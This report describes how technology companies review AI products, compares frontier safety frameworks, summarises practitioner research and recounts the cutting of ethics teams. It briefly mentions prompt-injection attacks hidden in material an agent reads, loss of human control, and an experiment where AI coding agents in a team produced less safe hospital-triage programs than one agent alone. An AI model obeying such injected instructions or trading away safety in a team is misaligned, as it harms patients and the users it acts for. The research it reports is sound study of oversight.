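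Outside groups also test Google's models. For Gemini 3, Google gave early access to bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and obtained assessments from independent evaluators, including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. It then published a report explaining why it considered the model safe to release. In its 2025 answers, Google wrote that outside groups design their own tests and that their results go to the developers and to governance groups. Some groups that tested the earlier Gemini 1.5 worked on it full time and others for one or two days a week, so the amount of scrutiny in external testing can vary widely.

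### Launch review at Microsoft, step by step

Microsoft gives more detail than Google about the route that a product takes to release. For most generative-AI products it runs roughly as follows:

1. The product team answers a small set of factual questions. Software uses the answers to assign a risk level and select the requirements that apply. Microsoft's screening also includes questions about uses that the EU's AI Act bans.
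2. The team works out what could go wrong, tests for it and adds safeguards.
3. If the product meets a criterion for sensitive use, the team notifies the Office of Responsible AI, whose specialists often set requirements beyond the standard ones. Microsoft also keeps a list of restricted uses, which it limits or forbids.
4. Experts from the responsible-AI community examine how the team has handled the risks. They can recommend or require more work.
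5. The team may release the product to a limited group first, and it watches for problems after each stage.

According to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the developers of lower-risk products generally do their own manual red teaming, which others then check during the launch review. The company's AI Red Team, which is separate from the product teams, tests high-risk products.

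Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars, went through most of these steps. It needed a Sensitive Use review because it acts on a user's behalf. The reviewers and the AI Red Team were concerned about inaccurate work, harmful content and attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads. The product team made Cowork ask for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. It also made the agent refuse to evaluate an individual employee's performance. Microsoft released Cowork to early-access customers in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

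Cowork's safeguards address the risks that the reviewers named, as one would expect if the review had worked. But Microsoft does not say which safeguards the reviewers asked for and which the product team would have added anyway. Engineers building an agent that sends emails might well have thought of an approval button themselves.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a stricter process for the company's most advanced models. Staff first test general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, for early warning of dangerous capabilities. They run these benchmarks during and after pretraining, after post-training and before deployment, and then at least every six months. If a model shows frontier capabilities, testers try to draw out its most dangerous ones, for instance by fine-tuning it or connecting it to tools. They rate its ability to help with weapons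 or cyberattacks, and its capacity to work autonomously, as low, medium, high or critical.

A model with low or medium ratings can go ahead with suitable safeguards. One with a high or critical rating needs further review and mitigation, then another assessment. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, and to keep them paused until it can.

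The staff must then argue, in a written recommendation to the executive officers in charge of AI governance, that the remaining risk is low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh it, and that the safeguards and documentation allow secure deployment. These officers "or their delegates" make the final decision, and they must also consider whether the staff tried in good faith to find the model's full abilities. The process is subject to internal audit and board oversight.

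Microsoft does not specify how senior a delegate must be, so a decision by the company's president or by someone several levels below him would satisfy the rule. In February 2026 Microsoft added loss of human control over a model and large-scale manipulation of people to its list of dangers. It has not yet set rating thresholds for either, so it is unclear what result would trigger the pause it has committed to.

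### Six companies compared

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon have also published frameworks for their most capable models. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's the Responsible Scaling Policy, Meta's the Frontier AI Framework and Amazon's the Frontier Model Safety Framework. The table shows these four companies' arrangements as set out in 2025 versions of the frameworks. The last column marks later changes that may affect those arrangements.

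| Company | Document and date | Who reviews or recommends | Who decides on release | Oversight | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Progress report, February 2026 | Test teams and expert reviewers | DeepMind's Launch Review forum, for models | AGI Futures Council advises the board and management | Different DeepMind council named in April 2025; teams reorganised in 2026 |
| Microsoft | Frontier framework, February 2026 | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers or their delegates | Internal audit and the board | Wider Responsible AI Standard rewritten by September 2026 |
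| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders | Company leadership | Safety and Security Committee of the board | Teams reorganised in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025 | Staff who evaluate the model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Policy rewritten in February 2026 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Specialists from several fields | Senior leaders | Not specified in detail | AI divisions reorganised in 2025 |
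| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | Evaluation team | Senior leadership | Not specified in detail | New head of AI models in December 2025 |

At most of these companies, senior managers make release decisions with advice from specialists. This is unsurprising, since a release affects the whole business, but these managers are usually also responsible for revenue and for keeping up with competitors. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave a named safety officer a share in the decision. He was also a senior executive, so this check came from within management.

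OpenAI separates the roles most clearly. Its Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, its leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the result. OpenAI announced in 2024 that this committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its safety concerns. The committee can therefore overrule management, but only if directors learn of a problem in time. It existed when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, but mild unease among testers is the kind of information that may never reach the board.

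The four frameworks from 2025 are also narrower than the word "safety" suggests, because they deal with catastrophic misuse and similar dangers rather than everyday mistakes, such as a hiring tool that ranks women below men. Ordinary product review matters far more than these frameworks for most of the errors that users meet, but companies usually publish less about it.

Company charts go out of date quickly. In 2025, Microsoft named its Aether committee as part of its responsible-AI community. Its 2026 written description of the governance structure covers the council, the vice-presidents, the division leaders and the champions, but not Aether. That omission alone doesn't mean Microsoft has closed the committee or reduced its role.

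### A dedicated team or a shared duty

Independence is the strongest argument for a dedicated team. Microsoft describes its AI Red Team as a central group that "operates independently of product teams". People who build a product know how they meant it to work and tend to test it that way. They also have something to lose if the launch is delayed. A tester outside the product team has neither problem, provided the product's managers do not control her budget or career.

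A central team can also employ experts whom no single product team would hire. Microsoft's sensitive-use specialists include people with backgrounds in law, cybersecurity, social science and international relations, and they can consult a panel with expertise in human rights and privacy. The specialists have received more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, so a problem that is new to a product team may be one they have already seen in many other products.

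The third advantage is that responsibility is clear. When a product team doesn't know whether a use is sensitive, the Office of Responsible AI has to give an answer, and everyone knows who gave it if it turns out badly.

Those who favour spreading responsibility for AI ethics across a company start with its engineers. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) argues that responsible AI "has to be embedded in development processes, supported by practical tools", and that "governance only works when people can put it into practice". Richardson and King describe Google's approach in similar terms, as "fully embedded within our product development and research lifecycles".

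The case for this is strong because some of the most important decisions come long before a launch review. Microsoft's developers, for example, removed violent images and images of child abuse from the training data for its image generators, which made the models less likely to learn to produce such images. A reviewer who arrived a week before release could have asked for a better filter, but retraining the models would have been slow and expensive.

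The number of products is also a reason to spread the work across teams. Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, and the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative-AI products and features in the year to June 2026. That is roughly one operation for every 25 reviews, although the periods overlap only partly and one operation may cover several products. The central red team cannot have examined most products separately. Unless the company hired many more testers or released much less, someone in the product teams had to examine the rest.

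Another, less convincing argument for a shared duty is that a company can easily ignore or close a single ethics team, whereas a duty that belongs to every engineer does not depend on any one team. But a duty shared by thousands of people can lapse without anyone deciding to drop it, because each of them may assume that a colleague has done the check. This is also hard for outsiders to notice, since a newspaper can report that a company has closed its ethics team, but not that several hundred engineers have started to spend less time on testing.

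The arguments for product teams and for an independent team are mostly about different jobs. Product teams are better placed to design a safe system, and an independent team is better placed to test it and object to its release. Microsoft makes both arguments because it uses both kinds of team, and Google's combination of embedded work and central expert review looks similar.

A mixed system depends heavily on how it sorts products by risk. At Microsoft, the product team's answers to the opening questions largely determine how much scrutiny a product gets. Like a detection system, the questionnaire can therefore produce false negatives. Suppose 125 of 2,500 products need close review and the questionnaire correctly flags 96% of them. The other five would take the lighter route, where no specialist is looking for them. If the company then audited a random tenth of the products on that route,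 it would have a 59% chance of missing all five. Microsoft has added quality checks to its sorting process but does not give an error rate for it.

### How many launches change or stop

The number of reviews at Microsoft has grown quickly. Product teams submitted more than 1,300 generative-AI cases for expert guidance in 2024, and nearly twice as many in the year to June 2026. Almost a quarter of sensitive-use cases since 2019 arrived in that latest year. More than 30% of these recent cases involved agents or similar autonomous systems, and nearly 30% were products made for particular customers.

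Microsoft and Google describe these reviews without reporting how many ended in a refusal, a delay or a substantial change. Microsoft did say in 2023 that it had declined to build and deploy certain AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. Google had earlier held back its general-purpose face-recognition service. These cases show that a review can end in a refusal.

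Even a refusal rate would be hard to interpret on its own. A rate of 1% could mean that reviewers are timid, or that engineers have learned not to propose products that would fail review. A rate of 20% could mean strict reviewers or careless engineers. It would help to know how many products the reviewers approved unchanged, approved with conditions, delayed or refused, and how often an executive overruled them. The last figure would be especially useful because it would show what happens when the safety specialists and the business disagree.

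Microsoft's best published evidence of change comes from measurements taken before and after a mitigation. Its small Phi-3 language models produced 75% less harmful content on average after several rounds of testing and retraining. The red team also tested whether a speech-processing model in the later Phi-4 family would guess personal characteristics from a person's voice. It did so in 27% of test prompts, most often guessing the speaker's personality or place of origin. When the team added an instruction not to make such guesses, the rate fell to 0.4%.

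This is a large improvement, and it came from the kind of work responsible-AI teams are meant to do. But Microsoft chose which results to publish, so readers can't tell from them how many other faults its teams found and didn't fix. The Phi-4 fix also depends on an instruction supplied with the model, and because Microsoft released the Phi models openly, another developer can download one and leave the instruction out.

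## What practitioners report, and what trials with them found

Companies choose what to publish about their own reviews, so researchers have gone to the people who do the work. Interviews are the main method in the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, and controlled experiments are very rare. The field is young, and they found only two studies from 2019, compared with 49 from 2024. Their search ended in August 2025.

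### What has improved since 2019

Practitioners know much more about responsible AI than they used to. In studies published between 2019 and 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as part of their work, and some believed that their systems raised no such issues. In later studies, even people without a formal role in responsible AI could explain why it mattered. Some of the evidence for this change comes from comparing a recent survey with an older one of different people, so part of the difference may come from who answered. The researcher Vaast made a better comparison by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as an important issue.

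Daily work has changed too, most visibly in fairness testing. Many participants in the early studies had never tested for fairness. Others had started only after a public incident or because one colleague cared about the subject, and some found biases "by happenstance". Since 2023, researchers have met specialists who run dedicated testing pipelines and developers who test routinely. Some teams now look for bias in the training data while they are still deciding what to build.

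Staff also have more tools. Before 2022, few practitioners knew the free fairness toolkits, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360. In recent studies, practitioners use these toolkits to audit products and adapt the toolkits to their own work. Some employers now count good documentation, which people once did out of conscience, towards an employee's performance targets.

The change is partly due to law. European practitioners often trace their awareness to the EU's data protection rules, while Americans and Britons more often mention company policies and public debate. Deng and colleagues report that staff use regulation to argue for money and people, even before anyone enforces it. If so, the EU's decision to postpone its rules for high-risk systems may have temporarily weakened their case.

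### Why the work still loses out

Deng and colleagues report that more than 120 of the 161 papers, or about three in four, mention that companies give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. The same number mention that practitioners lack the expertise they need. These counts don't measure how many companies have each problem, because a paper based on a dozen interviews counts as much as a survey of 1,000 people, and researchers who set out to study obstacles will usually find some.

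Practitioners give specific examples of how responsible-AI work gets low priority. Managers assign engineers to the main model first, which leaves few people to test it for fairness. Responsible-AI staff often have to work to the product team's timetable, so they check systems only superficially. Leaders push back when the work costs money or delays a launch. Some practitioners have watched colleagues leave for jobs with more resources, and those who remain often take on extra duties and burn out. The problem is worse at start-ups, because they are struggling to survive and seldom have a dedicated team.

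The lack of expertise can do harm even when a company has good tools. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without knowing what each one measured. When groups have different base rates, an imperfect system cannot satisfy all these metrics, so someone who runs them all will probably find one that makes the system look fair. Participants in another study tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded people's sex. But a model can often infer sex from the remaining data, much as Amazon's recruiting tool picked up on verbs that men used more often.

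More than 100 papers report that rules and tools are too general to guide everyday decisions. For example, a company policy might require a chatbot to be fair without defining fairness for a system that can produce any sentence. Practitioners who work on chatbots told researchers that the standard toolkits, designed for systems that sort cases into categories, don't help them judge a whole conversation.

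Most of the research concerns those older sorting and predicting systems. Deng and colleagues warn that the findings may not apply to generative AI, and they call for studies inside frontier laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where work moves faster and the stakes are higher. Outsiders therefore know especially little about daily practice at the companies that have published the most detailed safety frameworks.

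### Ethics owners and the beliefs of their industry

*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) argues that more staff and better tools might not be enough if the company's own assumptions get in the way. The paper draws on interviews with 17 people who had taken on responsibility for ethics at well-known technology companies, all with more than 1,000 employees and a base or large office in California. One interviewee, at a business-software company, had adapted the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guide for turning away problematic customers.

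Her work shows what an "ethics owner" can achieve and why the job is awkward. Outside critics object to how the industry thinks and makes money. The ethics owner must answer them with methods that her colleagues, who mostly share that thinking, will accept. Metcalf and colleagues describe three beliefs that limit what an ethics owner can do.

Meritocracy is the belief that talented people rise to the top and that their talent carries over to other fields. If engineers are seen as the most talented people at a company, they also seem the right people to judge whether a product could harm someone, and they may dismiss a fear as technically unrealistic. Ethics training and codes of conduct fit this belief because they rely on individuals to make better decisions. When something goes wrong, the company can blame an individual and leave its own procedures unchanged.

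Technological solutionism, the belief that every problem has a technical fix, leads companies to look for a checklist or software that will settle an ethical question permanently. One management consultant told the researchers that an AI system would cause no trouble if its data were good and its developers had checked the data for fairness. Facebook's engagement target is a counterexample, because the goal was badly chosen and clean data would not have corrected it.

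Market fundamentalism is the belief that a company can do only what the market rewards. Interviewees felt pressure to propose safeguards that cost nothing, and an executive worried that a company would fall behind if it followed rules its rivals ignored. Several therefore defended ethics as a way to avoid losses. This argument can win a budget, but it gives a company no reason to prevent harm to people who are neither customers nor likely to sue.

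Metcalf and colleagues expected two bad results. First, companies would get used to small failures. They compare this with the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, in which engineers and managers conscientiously followed their risk procedures but gradually came to treat warning signs as normal. A company that keeps approving residual risk through a proper process could do the same. Second, companies would copy one another's visible gestures and share the same blind spots, because they publicise principles and toolkits but rarely discuss the products they decided not to launch. One engineer admitted that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results".

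The argument explains a lot, but 17 interviews from one region cannot show how often these beliefs defeat an ethics owner's efforts. Microsoft's later decision to stop inferring emotions from faces counts against a strong version of the argument. The company cited the lack of scientific agreement about what emotions are, in effect admitting that better engineering would not solve the problem.

A review can't replace its sources because it may misreport them, as Deng and colleagues' review does with *Owning Ethics*. The review cites the paper for the claim that some organisations explicitly told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for biases. In *Owning Ethics*, those words are the authors' own description of how companies tend to make decisions, not an instruction to staff.

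### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali and colleagues (2023) looked for more concrete obstacles. They interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI, and spent about 40 hours at talks, workshops and training sessions. They use pseudonyms for their interviewees.

They explain what they heard through decoupling, an idea that the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan developed in 1977. For example, a head teacher can announce a new teaching policy to satisfy parents, but is seldom in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it. Decoupling can occur when staff ignore a policy, or when they follow it faithfully without achieving its purpose.

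For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed a technology organisation for about 22 hours. One data scientist skipped the fairness section of a design form, and another team completed its assessment forms retrospectively, only to show clients that it had complied. The large number of reviews at Microsoft is good evidence that its staff do not simply ignore the review policy, but much weaker evidence that the reviews achieve their purpose.

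Ali and colleagues think that AI ethics is especially prone to the second kind of decoupling, because its results are hard to measure and it has little to do with a company's main business, releasing products. The ethics workers they interviewed found colleagues mostly friendly and willing to help in principle, but had no power to require changes before a launch, so they had to rely on persuasion.

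Many interviewees named a lack of support from leadership as their main problem. They also described in detail how launch dates got in their way. Executives set these dates partly to satisfy investors, and product managers control the time and money a team can spend on anything else. An interviewee called Sam recalled teams telling her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Many teams made the problem worse by asking for advice only after they had trained a model, when a major change would be expensive. Interviewees had much better experiences when a team consulted them while still designing the product.

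Siva, a director at a large company, had never consulted his company's fairness team and thought that a small team could not possibly audit every product. He was probably right about that, since even Microsoft's central red team cannot examine most of Microsoft's products. He also said that ethical problems rarely surfaced at his company because it was well managed, but academics had publicly criticised it several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

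Metrics were another obstacle, because many technology companies steer by a few main figures, such as revenue or monthly users, and judge employees by how much they raise those figures. James, a doctoral student, interned at a company that depended on engagement. His team had to find evidence that the platform was doing enough harm that inaction would cost the company more than slowing the platform down. He saw no such evidence while he was there. Such proof would have required predicting the future, and without it the company carried on as before.

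Fairness metrics do not remove this obstacle. When one interviewee introduced engineers to a fairness toolkit, they asked whether the pass mark was 80% or 85%. He could not answer, because the right figure depends on what the product does and whom its mistakes hurt.

The third obstacle was reorganisation. James had three managers in three months and could not find out which projects earlier staff had tried. Reorganisation is especially damaging to people who rely on persuasion, because a responsible-AI specialist may spend a year earning a product manager's trust and then lose the benefit when either of them moves. Google, OpenAI and Meta have all reorganised teams since the start of 2025, so the problem has probably not gone away.

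Because the process depended so much on individuals, they also carried the risk. Sam felt it was dangerous to argue loudly for slowing down, since nothing in the normal process provided for it. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, left because he expected to be the one who discovered a serious problem just before a launch, with no protection if he had to become a whistleblower. Ayesha, a Black woman who had worked at several companies, felt obliged to speak up about harm but had to stay diplomatic with colleagues who were hostile to her. Many interviewees thought people from marginalised backgrounds faced the greatest risk, partly because they were often the most committed to the work.

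These accounts show that some people were afraid to object, which is harmful in itself because a frightened employee may keep a concern to herself. Researchers would need personnel records to establish whether companies promote objectors less often or push them out more often.

Ali and colleagues don't regard all of this work as ethics washing, because some interviewees did get products changed. Dave found out who had influence in a team before he presented his results. Kate avoided the word "fairness" and offered to help engineers build a better product. Getting changes made this way depends on which specialist meets which manager, so two similar faults may be treated very differently. A few interviewees described, and mostly liked, a more reliable system in which every product had an early impact assessment and sensitive ones went to a committee for approval.

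### Where surveys and interviews disagree

Surveys reach more people than interviews. The 28 survey papers in the review had about 200 respondents on average. Bughin's 2024 survey, one of the largest, covered more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe. Deng and colleagues do not name the survey's sponsor, which could matter because a firm that sells compliance services, for example, has a reason to stress the difficulties.

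Executives in Bughin's survey broadly agreed that their companies had responsible-AI policies. Ali and colleagues got a different impression when they wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. Six replies are far too few to generalize from, but the two findings are compatible, because an executive may have approved a policy that a product manager has never seen. Decoupling would produce this pattern in survey data. The executives also reported trouble putting published guidelines into practice, as did the interviewees.

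Another survey seems to support the interviews more directly. Ali and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of algorithm auditors by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, in which 80% reported making recommendations that nobody had implemented. However, an auditor with one unimplemented recommendation out of 50 would count towards the 80%, so the survey does not show that companies ignore most of the advice they get.

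People's survey answers can also differ from what they do. Nahar and colleagues classed six of the 29 participants in a later trial as "indifferent". These people rated responsible AI as important, but their accounts of their past projects suggested they had done little about it. Surveys that ask only about attitudes therefore tend to make practice look better than it is.

In 2022, Jakesch and colleagues asked AI practitioners and a representative sample of Americans similar questions about their priorities for AI. The public cared more about transparency, accountability and privacy than the practitioners did, while practitioners were more willing to put fairness ahead of performance. The people who choose which errors to reduce may therefore rank them differently from the people affected by them.

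### Who took part, and what they could not know

Interviewees can describe a launch that went ahead over their objections, but they usually cannot know whether their proposals would have made the product safer. Few of the researchers could check what they heard against test results or launch records. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of the others declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The researchers also told participants that they were interested in organisational barriers, which would prompt people to talk about them.

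Most participants come from a few Western countries, though Deng and colleagues are inconsistent about the American share. They put it at four studies in five, but elsewhere report that 38% of studies recruited participants in the United States and 14% in Britain. Either way, the research leans heavily towards the West. This bias could affect the findings themselves, as well as how widely they apply. In one comparison, American practitioners worried that big data would deepen racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners were more hopeful that it would narrow income gaps between regions.

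The researchers are often close to the people they study. About a fifth of the papers have an author from industry, and the review's nine authors had all published studies that it covers. Five of them work at Microsoft, and the review includes Microsoft tools among its examples of progress. Insiders can reach people who would not talk to a stranger, but they have less freedom to criticise their employer. Even so, the review's most prominent findings, low priority and poor support, are unflattering to companies.

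### Two trials with practitioners

The organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed had a keen governance team that gave data scientists coaching, forms and training, but the data scientists still did the minimum. When the researchers asked one of them about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately answered, "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". The researchers suspected that news coverage had taught people to think of AI harm only in terms of race and gender, so people stopped looking for harms if their system seemed to involve neither.

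Nahar and colleagues responded with "sticky stories", which a language model generates to show how an engineer's own system might unexpectedly hurt someone. In one example, a company uses AI to schedule lift repairs. The system learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift and keeps postponing that lift's maintenance, until the one disabled employee who depends on it is trapped for hours. The researchers wanted stories that were concrete, severe, surprising, varied and relevant.

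To test the sticky stories, the researchers recruited practitioners with an advertisement about evaluating machine learning in general, to avoid attracting only enthusiasts for responsible AI. Each of the 29 participants looked for possible harms in one of their own projects, using questions from Microsoft's assessment guide. They did the first task without help. For the second, the researchers randomly gave them either sticky stories or ordinary stories of similar length that a language model wrote from a simple request. The table gives the averages.

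| | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first task (no stories) | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second task | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in first task | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Harms listed in second task | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| New categories of harm in second task | 0.3 | 1.4 |

People with sticky stories spent twice as long on the second task as people with ordinary ones. The paper's introduction puts the difference at ten times, which these averages do not support. The sticky-story group had been quicker on the first task, before anyone saw a story, so comparing each group with its own starting point would exaggerate the effect. Some of the extra time went on reading, because participants could ask for more stories, and one spent 31 minutes on five of them.

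The rise in new categories of harm is more interesting, because it suggests that people thought of things they would otherwise have missed. One participant, who worked on code generation, at first dismissed responsible AI as irrelevant to his field. After reading the stories, he conceded that his system might serve programmers badly if their code was not in English. But nobody rated how likely the listed harms were, and the system selected stories for severity and surprise, so an engineer could come away worrying about a bizarre accident and still overlook a common fault. In a separate check, 89% of the selected stories were judged relevant, compared with 98% of the ordinary ones.

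There is little evidence that the effect lasted. The researchers wrote to 25 participants after two months, and nine replied. All six who had seen sticky stories described changes to their work, such as recruiting a more diverse group for data collection. The three from the other group reported little or no change. People who had changed something were probably more likely to reply, and nobody checked their accounts. Three of the trial's authors also co-wrote the review by Deng and colleagues.

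Designers and product managers often cannot follow an engineer's plan for an AI system well enough to criticise it. *AI LEGO* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a web tool meant to address this. The tool divides the plan into blocks, one for each stage of development, and gives reviewers a checklist for each stage. The full version also uses a language model to generate descriptions of people the system might affect and concerns they might have.

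The trial involved 18 practitioners in six teams, each with an engineer, a product manager and a designer. The engineer wrote plans for three systems based on real AI incidents, with the names removed. The product manager and designer then separately looked for design choices that could cause harm. Every team worked in three ways, in an order that varied between teams: with an ordinary Google document containing a standard table of harms, with the simple version of the tool, and with the full version.

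The 12 reviewers found an average of 1.9 problems when using the Google document, 3.7 when using the simple tool and 5.6 when using the full one. Two of the researchers rated every problem without knowing which tool the reviewer had used. They rated problems found with the new tools as more likely to occur, with a median of at least 3 on a four-point scale, compared with 2 for the Google document. Severity ratings did not differ significantly. The likelihood ratings strengthen the evidence from the counts, because reviewers who were merely encouraged to write more would probably have listed less plausible problems.

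The trial did not test whether anyone would fix the faults. A team with time to correct two faults before a launch can choose better from a list of five or six, but it can still correct only two. The teammates were also strangers who never met during the exercise, so no engineer had to accept or reject a colleague's criticism. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their design assumes cooperative engineers. One designer said she had not considered who in her organisation would want a tool for finding problems.

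In both trials, participants had a quiet hour, a $35 gift card and no launch deadline. The interviews suggest that practitioners most often lack time and authority at work, so the trials removed the main obstacles. The trials are good evidence that people can notice more harms with modest help. To find out whether such help changes what companies release, a company could randomly assign product teams to use a tool or follow the normal process, then count the faults each group corrected before launch.

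One experiment on responsibility used AI agents in place of people. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that agents can behave less ethically in a team than alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) then asked a manager agent and eight coding agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program could not both catch nearly every case and stay within budget. With the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for a single agent's. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap. Naming one of them as safety lead worked on three models but unevenly on the other two, and only a lead combined with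 a written safety specification worked reliably. This is weak support for a dedicated responsible-AI team, because the lead could change any file in the project, while most of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed had the responsibility without that power. The agents also had no promotion to lose and no manager pressing for a launch.

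## What happened to the teams that were cut, moved or closed

Companies have dismissed responsible-AI staff, moved them to other departments and divided their work among product teams. News reports tend to describe all three as closures, but someone who does the same work under a new manager has lost much less than someone who has lost her job.

### Google's Ethical AI team

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, a research group that studied how AI systems can harm people. In 2020 they wrote a paper with outside linguists about the dangers of large language models, such as the energy needed to train them and the prejudices they pick up from text. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. She replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had objected, and offered to agree on a leaving date if it refused.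 She also criticised Google's treatment of women and minority staff in an email to colleagues. In December 2020 Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru maintains that Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, wrote that the paper overlooked recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,000 other people signed a letter that called the episode research censorship. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell too, for moving confidential files out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how managers had treated Gebru, and her supporters saw the dismissal as retaliation.

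The team survived. Google put it under Marian Croak, a senior engineer, and announced in May 2021, within months of losing both leaders, that it would double its AI ethics research staff to 200. Some of the leaders' colleagues still doubted Google's commitment and left, including Alex Hanna, who joined the research institute that Gebru had founded.

### Twitter, Microsoft and Meta

Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, led by Rumman Chowdhury, had an unusually visible success. Users had complained that the software cropping photos in their feeds preferred white faces. The team tested it in 2021 and found that it favoured white people over black people by 4% and women over men by 8%. Twitter largely stopped automatic cropping in its phone apps. Chowdhury concluded that people, not an algorithm, should decide how to crop a picture.

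Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. About a week later he dismissed roughly half the staff, including Chowdhury and nearly all of her team. He justified the cuts by saying the company was losing more than $4 million a day. Critics pointed out that he had promised to make Twitter's algorithms more transparent, which was part of the team's job.

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped engineers and designers apply the company's AI principles to particular products. According to the newsletter Platformer, the team shrank from about 30 members in 2020 to about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. An executive told the team at the time that Microsoft's leaders wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. Most of the people who left in the reorganisation moved to other jobs at Microsoft. In March 2023, Platformer reported that Microsoft was closing the rest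 of the team.

Microsoft replied that it had increased the number of people doing responsible-AI work in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI, which stayed open. In May 2023 it counted nearly 350 people doing this work, more than a third of them full-time. Former members of the closed team told Platformer that the office wrote general principles, while their team had shown engineers how to apply them to a particular design. The team had also warned that Microsoft's image generator could imitate living artists, and had suggested blocking artists' names in prompts. Microsoft launched the tool in its first test countries without the block, but said it had made other changes in response.

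In November 2023 Meta split up its Responsible AI team, which Quiñonero Candela had started when the company was still called Facebook. Most members moved to the division that builds generative-AI products, and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said this would bring them closer to the products under development. Business Insider reported earlier that year that layoffs had already left the team a shell with little autonomy, so the split may have had less effect than it appeared to.

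Meta then changed how it reviews products. NPR reported in May 2025, from internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, possibly including some on young people's safety and on misinformation. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Previously, human assessors had to approve a change before it reached users. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people still handled new or complicated ones. Former employees feared that engineers with little training in risk would end up judging their own products. In October 2025 Meta also cut jobs in its risk organisation, saying that automated controls now did more of the work. Meta has not published a comparison of the risks missed by the human assessors and by the new system, which would help to settle the argument.

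### OpenAI's earlier safety teams

OpenAI formed its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. OpenAI described this as integrating the work more deeply into its research.

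Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his group had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported soon afterwards that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never provided the promised 20%. If that is right, the team had lost much of its ability to do the work before OpenAI disbanded it.

In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for much more capable AI. In February 2026 it disbanded the Mission Alignment team. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reported that the team's members had taken other roles at the company and that its leader, Josh Achiam, had become chief futurist. Achiam left OpenAI a few months later.

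### OpenAI in the summer of 2026

OpenAI reorganised its safety work again in July 2026. According to WIRED, its safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the demands on safety were increasing because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often. According to the Free Press Journal (2026), the company reorganised the teams to involve safety staff more directly in decisions about models, products and launches.

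That would address practitioners' common complaint that engineers consult them too late. But The Next Web noted that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead for the second time in less than two years. Glaese is now responsible for both the progress of research and its safety. If the two conflict, she may settle the matter herself, without anyone more senior having to hear about it.

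Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, also left in July, after less than a year. The company did not announce her departure, which the Financial Times reported in August in *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*. Bakalar had worked on ethical approaches to building models, how people interact with AI and whether machines could be conscious. A person familiar with her job told the newspaper that she had been OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist and that nobody had replaced her. OpenAI responded that ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team" and that several research teams dealt with it.

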